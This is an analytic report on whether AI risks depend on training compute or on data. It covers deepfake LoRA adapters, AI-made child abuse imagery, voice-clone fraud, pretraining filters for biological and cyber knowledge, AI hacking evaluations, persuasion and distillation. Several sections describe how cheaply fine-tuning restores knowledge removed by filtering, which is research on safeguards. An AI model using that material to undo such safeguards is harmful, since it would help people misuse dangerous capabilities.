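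GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, has 175 billion parameters. LoRA reduced the number that had to be trained by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, and it did at least as well as full fine-tuning in the paper's tests. A ten-thousandth of GPT-3 is 17.5 million parameters, which take up about 35 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. A file that small is easy to send to others, who can use it with their own copy of the base model.

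The user does only a tiny share of the computation. Stability AI reported that training an early version of Stable Diffusion, its downloadable image model, took 150,000 hours on A100 chips. At full speed, that is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold. Training an adapter for fifteen minutes on a home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second takes 9 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of the computation used for the base model. Both the base model and the adapter therefore fall below the EU's threshold.

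### Counting deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many such models people share publicly. They collected metadata (names, tags, descriptions and download counts) from Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people publish models. On Civitai, they counted every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant photorealistic pictures of a real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five also carried a LoRA tag.

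Not all the people depicted were famous. More than a thousand of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers. One uploader had published 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

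The study's best-known figures, 20 images and 15 minutes, are less well supported than its counts. The number of images comes from uploaders' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time comes from a YouTube tutorial. Hawkins and colleagues did not train any adapters to check these figures, and some of the most popular models used around 200 images. The tutorial also assumes a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which most home computers lack.

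For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images either, so they can't establish how convincing the models' images are or how many are sexual. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide that purpose. The counts also leave out models their makers kept private.

The study does offer some evidence that the quality of the base model matters. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Photographs of actresses were no easier to find than before, but people had a better free model to adapt with them. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase. If it did, users had been limited by the lack of a model that took a company's spending on compute to train, and the company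 removed that limit by publishing the model.

### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, has seen offenders use the same technique. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum where analysts found 202 models in December 2025. Some reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars. The IWF says a realistic likeness of a particular child requires 20 to 30 pictures, though it describes no test of that figure.

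The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

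The latest figures cover only still images, and 2025 was probably a low year for those. The IWF's totals imply about 7,000 in 2024, if it counted them the same way. Even so, 6,310 in six months is a much faster rate than in either year.

These numbers depend on what analysts can find, and the IWF can't see models that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted networks. The totals also don't separate pictures made with adapters from those made in other ways, so they measure the growth of the material better than they measure LoRA's part in it.

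Offenders prefer open-weight models that run on their own computers, and some forums ban members who try to use cloud services for this purpose. The forums' users worry that a company could trace them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do either once the model runs on someone else's machine.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording earned $150. He used ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024).

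Recordings of a president are plentiful, so Barrington and colleagues tested how well the same service could copy ordinary people. They gave it two recordings from each of 220 speakers. About 300 listeners then heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. This table shows how often the median listener answered yes:

| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
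| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and tried to tell which were artificial. They recognised 61 per cent of the clones, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, and mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

Clones did worse in *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment that collected almost 125,000 judgments of recordings of 100 public figures. In 41 per cent of responses, listeners took a clone and a real recording of the same speaker for two different people. Listeners may be harder to fool when they already know a voice, which would also help a parent whose "daughter" rings asking for money. But a frightened parent on a bad line cannot easily compare voices, and a fraudster who calls hundreds of families needs to convince only a few.

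Reported losses to this kind of fraud are small so far. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints from the public that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. "Distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may use a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million.

Losses from voice cloning could be higher or lower than that $5 million. Some investment scams use fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives, and some fraudsters clone a manager's voice to request a payment, but the FBI doesn't say how much of the money these fakes brought in. Many victims also never realise that AI was involved. On the other hand, a caller can run a distress scam without cloning a voice, by crying and speaking indistinctly.

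### When one photograph is enough

An impersonator no longer has to make an adapter, because many image generators since 2025 have let users attach a photograph of a person to a written request and receive a new picture of that person. Black Forest Labs released one such model, FLUX.1 Kontext, that year, including a version that people could download.

These tools use the photograph as a reference, so the user does not have to train anything. During its original training, the model learned to keep a face the same while changing the clothes, pose or background. It can then do this for people it has never seen, much as a face-recognition network can compare the faces of strangers. The company's computation has mostly replaced the extra pictures that users once had to supply.

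A single photograph leaves gaps. If it shows a face from the front, for example, the model has to invent the profile, which may look natural but be wrong. More pictures can correct such errors, which may be why offenders were still trading adapters in December 2025.

For many abusers, a rough likeness is good enough. Nudify apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, were already in use in schools in 2023. In one Spanish case that year, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped make or spread the images. In 2024, fake sexual images circulated in more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers. The IWF reports that a single application can now produce abusive images with little effort and no technical skill.

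Impersonation complicates the argument for controlling data. A hospital can refuse to share its patients' records, and an intelligence agency can lock up its intercepts, but a usable portrait of almost anyone is on a staff page, a school website or a friend's phone. Once a capable model is free to download, neither compute nor data is scarce for the person making the fake. Impersonation therefore supports the complaint that compute thresholds overlook dangerous systems, but restricting access to the victim's data is unlikely to stop those systems from being used.

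Developers have more control over the data that go into the base model. The IWF explains that a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual activity looks like can combine the two, which makes this a case of derivation. Hawkins and colleagues suggest filtering out more sexual material before training, so that the model has less to combine with a stranger's face. They expect only limited benefits, because users can add such material back through fine-tuning. Some of the 202 models on the dark-web forum were fine-tuned to add sexual content rather than a particular child's likeness.

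Families can still reduce the number of pictures that strangers can find. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reported that Britain's National Crime Agency and the IWF have urged parents to make their accounts private or share photographs of their children only with close friends. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in the UK reported 420 cases of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may not have involved AI.

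Private accounts offer less protection from people the child knows. The IWF describes a Romanian case in which a high-school student used deepfake technology to "undress" 11 of his classmates. Even if none of them had posted a picture, he could have photographed them at school.

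## What happens when hazardous scientific or cyber data are added to a model or removed?

Hawkins and colleagues suggested removing sexual material from an image model's training data, but did not train a model to test how much this would help. Researchers in medicine, biology and computer security have run such experiments. Most of these experiments compare the abilities of matching models trained with and without certain material.

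### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

The best-known early demonstration added harmful guidance to a model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues used drug-design software in which one part invents molecules and another, trained on toxicity measurements, scores them so that chemists can avoid the dangerous ones. Urbina's team changed the software to favor toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The team did not make or test any of them.

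A few hours of computing is tiny by the standards of AI laws. The software could select for toxicity because it had toxicity data, which drug developers collect to keep patients safe. But the demonstration does not measure how much the data contributed, because the team did not report what the same generator would have produced without them. The molecules were also only predicted to be poisonous, so someone who wanted to use the list would still have to work out which predictions were right, and then make and handle the substance.

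### Language models that never read about medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared language models trained on educational web pages with and without the medical content. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, whereas even small models learn some medicine.

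The study compared two kinds of data filtering. Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, labels it medical. This can discard a lot of harmless text, and it can miss a sentence about drug side effects in an athlete's biography. Token filtering marks individual words or pieces of words, and the model being trained learns nothing from the marked ones. A stricter version also replaces them with a blank, so the model never sees them.

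For the largest model, strict token filtering had the same effect on medicine as a 7,000-fold loss of training compute. Document filtering was equivalent to a loss of about 30-fold. To get these figures, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models on unfiltered text and plotted their loss on medical articles against their training compute. For each filtered model, they used this curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss:

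slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^10) = 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP. One 7,000th of that is 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, enough to train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. So the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model one-eightieth its size. The document-filtered model predicted it about as well as an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.

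The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending the curve below the measured sizes. The 30-fold figure is more reliable because it lies well within the measured range.

Token filtering also had a large effect in other tests. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. One answered a health question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models with strict token filtering refused them twice as often as unfiltered models did.

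Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As models grow, filtered ones improve at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones, so extra compute widens the gap. Kim and colleagues estimated that better training could make up for a roughly fivefold shortage of general text. Filtering creates a far more severe shortage by removing nearly all the text on one subject, and compute did little to make up for it.

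### Filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of training data and measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The test covers biology and laboratory techniques that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves.

Their filter began with a list of specialist terms. The strictest version removed any document that contained two or more of them, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the final-stage documents that the strictest version removed. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens,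 which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the test, and filtering brought the score close to chance without hurting unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related text. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to refuse or forget, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

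That is a great improvement over other safeguards, but overcoming it costs an attacker very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single data-centre chip and costs about $50. The 300 million tokens equal about 0.05 per cent of the text the model had already been trained on. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. If the text were secret, finding it would be far harder than paying for the chip.

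Filtering also did nothing to stop the models from using hazardous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that disrupting the model's internal processing of the topic helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Anthropic found a much smaller effect in its own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models trained from scratch with and without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The company describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which fell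 from 8.7 points to 5.8. Filtering did not significantly reduce scores on tests of harmless abilities.

The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a leading model would lose. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. Choosing what to remove also proved hard. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the most accurate classifier was a large model given written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

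Some companies already filter the training data of models they release. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous knowledge, especially about biosecurity, from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that companies rarely explain how they prepare their data. Outsiders cannot tell from a statement like OpenAI's how much the model would have known without the filtering.

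### Biological models without viruses

Models of proteins and DNA are a more direct test of the claim about data, because they are small and specialised. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so scientists can write it as a string of letters. By learning to fill in hidden letters in these strings, a protein language model learns which changes a protein can undergo and still work. This knowledge helps researchers design vaccines and medicines, but it could also help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

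The developers of two prominent models therefore left viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its openly released version of ESM3. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the excluded viruses.

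Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how easily that ability could return in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned the model on all but one of the virus species in a genus (a group of closely related species), then checked how well it predicted the DNA of the one left out. In both genera they tried, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip made the left-out virus as predictable as the harmless DNA from the original training.

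They then left out a genus and fine-tuned the model on its more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, the missing genus became about 20 per cent easier to predict but remained harder to predict than the harmless DNA. In the other family, there was no significant improvement even after twice as many fine-tuning steps. Withholding data on one dangerous species therefore achieves little if data on its close relatives are available, but withholding a larger group, such as a genus, can leave a lasting gap in what the model can predict.

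Fine-tuning also restored the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations. After 29 chip-hours of training on viral sequences, the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a model trained without filtering. (A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Wei and colleagues also got about 0.16 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the internal values that Evo 2 computes as it reads a sequence. They conclude that the filtered model already contained some of the relevant knowledge. However, fitting the formula still required 5,600 laboratory measurements of viral mutations.

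All these correlations are weak, and Wei and colleagues state that their results don't show a real-world threat. Chan and colleagues describe another test of Evo 2, in which fine-tuning on 110 human-infecting viruses gave the model only a modest ability to recognise variants that escape immunity.

### Adding compute and adding the missing data

No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists, so nobody can say exactly how much capability it lost through filtering. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by training their own models with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. The largest model therefore used 375 times as much training compute as the smallest.

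Their main test used experiments in which laboratories had mutated a protein in many ways and measured how well each version worked. The models had to rank the same mutations from most to least damaging. This table shows how much the correlation with the laboratory ranking improved between the smallest and the largest model:

| Proteins tested | Gain with full data | Gain without viral proteins | Share of the gain kept |
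|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 | 36% |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 | 99% |

The additional compute helped the filtered models as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but on viral proteins it gave the filtered models only about 36 per cent of the usual benefit. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 60 per cent, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for other proteins.

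The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest model needed at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.4 per cent of its original training compute, to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins as well as its unfiltered counterpart. That is 12 to 20 hours on one chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The ability to rank mutations returned sooner, after roughly $16 to $23 of computing at the same price. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

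So a 375-fold increase in compute could not make up for the missing data, but adding the data eliminated the deficit with very little compute. Few experiments separate the effects of data and compute so clearly. Someone with $80 and the viral sequences would be better off than someone with a much larger computer and no sequences. None of these models comes near a legal compute threshold. Even the largest originally took only about 1/1,800 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train.

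The experiment also shows why filtering offers little protection in this field. The data determine what a model can do, but most viral sequences are in public databases, where anybody can get them. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing these sequences. The result is more encouraging for data that are not yet public, and the researchers suggest controlling access to hazardous data or to the models. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, for example, would restrict only the most dangerous pathogen data.

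Narrow restrictions of that kind may provide much of the benefit. Removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses eliminated 0.11 per cent of the training entries. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives eliminated 4.8 per cent, 42 times as many, but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to a 650-million-parameter model's predictions of viral proteins. The damage from the narrower filters was also mostly confined to the families removed.

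Several findings weaken the case. One family of viruses accounts for about half the loss in the models' ability to rank mutations, and it is the only family for which the researchers are confident of any loss. The filter made almost no difference in two other families, which account for 14 of the 31 viral tests. The unfiltered models were best at the family with the largest loss, so perhaps they had not learned enough about the other families for a filter to remove much. ESM-2 is a weak model of viruses, and filtering might reduce a better model's ability more.

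Data that the filter allowed could also partly make up for the data it removed. After fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33 per cent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered model remained behind.

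Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and with one design, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. Restoring the lost ability also took more training as the models grew, and the researchers think this could become an obstacle for much larger ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, by contrast, larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover.

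The filtering experiments measured how well models answered exam questions, predicted text and ranked mutations, not harm, and nobody knows how a change in such scores translates into the ability to make a weapon. Chan and colleagues review studies that come closer to measuring harm. In a trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to virus work. In another study, which used tasks done at a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Some researchers think such trials underestimate the danger, because the need for practical laboratory experience is a weaker barrier than most people assume.

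### Moonshot's hacking experiment

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison for a far larger model and a different hazard, hacking. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software during this further training, although the company had not set out to teach it to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that some of the ability came from security material mixed into general training text, and the rest from security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

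Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed the security material from both training stages and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts. It then tested both versions on their ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, using a test of its own. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version succeeded in 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version in 81 per cent and the older Kimi K3 in 33.3 per cent.

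Full training raised the score by 57.2 points, and training without the security material raised it by 47.7. The filtered version therefore kept 83 per cent of the gain, compared with 36 per cent for viral proteins by the same calculation.

The cut did double Kimi's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Because the uncut model already scored near the top of the test, the doubling may describe the effect better than the 9.5-point fall in its score. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scores 85.7 per cent, so the cut moved Kimi from just above that model to just below it. Kimi still succeeds at about four in five of these attacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download its weights by 4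 November.

### Why hacking may survive a filter better than virology

Part of this contrast comes from the difference between data that teach a skill and data that record facts. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, try something and learn from the error message. Programmers do most of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so a model can learn it from training data with no mention of attacks.

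Software is also well suited to training because a computer can run it. A model can attempt a programming task thousands of times, and another program can check each result. Compute can then generate new training data, as it did for AlphaZero. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes that model's progress to much more of this kind of training across hundreds of fields.

A model has no comparable way to practise on a virus inside a computer. A virus's proteins result from its particular evolutionary history, and a mutation's effect depends on the cells the virus infects and the immune system it meets. Someone has to measure these things in a laboratory or collect samples that reveal them. This may be why, in Maiwald and colleagues' two largest models, filtering did more damage to predictions of viral fitness, meaning how well a virus functions and spreads, than to predictions of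 whether a viral protein holds its shape. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn a lot about stability from bacteria and yeast, whereas fitness depends more on facts about the virus.

General programming ability cannot fully explain Kimi's score, though. On Moonshot's in-house test of long programming projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent and the older K3 scored 56, a small improvement beside the jump in hacking from 33.3 to 81. The two tests have different scales, so these gains can be compared only roughly. Perhaps the additional training taught the model to persist through long series of failed attempts. The filter may also have missed some useful material, because ordinary code contains many repairs to security flaws that nobody labelled as such.

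The older model, Kimi K3, gives another reason for caution, because skill at programming does not always bring skill at hacking. K3 was already a capable programmer. But NIST reported that in a US government test in July 2026, it failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder connected this weakness to an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If those outputs contained little about hacking, K3 could have picked up Fable's other abilities without that one. The accusation remains disputed, and the explanation is a guess.

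The experiments differ in other ways that could account for some of the contrast. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins before training began. Moonshot started from K3 without repeating its original training, so K3.1 Pro probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security. Kimi is also about a thousand times larger than the largest of the protein models. Kimi's test supplied the source code and a hint, so the model did not need to have learned about the flaw in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also became more capable when given the relevant documents.

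A developer would have to train a large programming model from scratch without security material to find out how much of hacking is a general skill, and this would cost far more than repeating the protein experiment. On present evidence, a developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject such as medicine and leave the rest nearly intact. Hacking is harder to separate from the programming that customers pay for, and a filter strict enough to remove most hacking skill would probably make the model worse at programming.

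## Where does compute still decide, and can compute thresholds be adapted?

If a model can learn much of hacking from ordinary programming, hacking is a good place to look for dangers that still depend on compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over one computer at a time.

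### Hacking tests on successive general models

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older.

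AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
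| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the jump between models is hard to dismiss. The security company Irregular measured a smaller jump on other tasks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

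There is some evidence that these gains did not come from a special hacking dataset. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two rival companies are unlikely to have found the same rare data at the same time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is further evidence, because it kept most of its hacking skill without the security material.

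These comparisons between products, however, don't isolate the effect of compute, because each new model also had different training methods and data. Some of the improvement also comes from compute used during the attack, which training thresholds don't count. AISI let models read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

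Rules for the largest models can also give defenders only a few months to fix their software before anyone can download a similarly capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

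### Finding where a photograph was taken

Working out where a photograph was taken was once a job for a specialised model. In 2023 Lukas Haas, Michal Skreta, Silas Alberti and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University built PIGEON to play GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where Google Street View pictures were taken. They trained it on 400,000 Street View pictures from 100,000 places. PIGEON named the right country 92 per cent of the time, and about 40 per cent of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location. It also won a six-match series against one of the game's best-known professionals.

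General models have since acquired the skill without being built for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which could enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it, and users soon found that it could often work out where ordinary holiday photographs were taken. One highly ranked GeoGuessr player blogged about a five-round match in which o3 narrowly outscored them. PIGEON and o3 played with different pictures, so we can't tell from these results which is more accurate. Outside the game, a general model has an advantage because it can also read a shop sign, recognise a bus company's colours and look both up on the web.

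A threshold that covers the general model would not remove the capability, because developers could still build it with little compute of their own. PIGEON's pictures came from a public website, and the Stanford team started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and then published. The team needed little compute because OpenAI had already done most of the computation. OpenAI trained its largest CLIP Vision Transformer, the type of model PIGEON used, for 12 days on 256 chips. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold.

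### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of model size, personal data and specialised training in one series of experiments. The experiments covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

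The table shows how much each change added to a model's persuasive effect. The last column gives the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain, at a rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10 times |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | About 2 times |
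| Reward model trained on persuasion, with open-weight models | 2.32 | About 29 times |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how people's opinions changed. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model rated most persuasive. Simply fine-tuning the chatbot on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

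With this help, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. That matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. GPT-4o is above the EU's threshold and the small Llama is well below it, so specialised data made up for the chatbot's lower training compute. The system as a whole was still large, though, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o was choosing the small model's words.

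The effect of compute is also less certain than it appears in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had trained for conversation using their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasion, slightly more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

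Personal data mattered least, which counts against the view that dangerous models depend on records about people. The test used only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political details. A file with years of purchases, movements and messages might help more. But most of the persuasion seems to have come from packing a conversation with claims of fact, which requires little information about the listener. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

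### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves its answers and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student also learns how to work through a problem. The saved answers are data, but they exist only because somebody paid to train the teacher.

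In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tested how much this helps by training two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. The first was given long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. The second learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model and solved 72.6 per cent, so the larger model's answers helped more than long reinforcement learning did.

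Training a model on a larger model's answers adds little to its compute count. Suppose a developer collects a billion tokens of answers from a teacher with 10^12 parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the answers takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the answers takes another 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act counts compute spent on generating synthetic data. Even with that included, the two steps add less than 0.3 per cent to the 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP that Meta had already spent on the Llama model, and the total excludes the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher.

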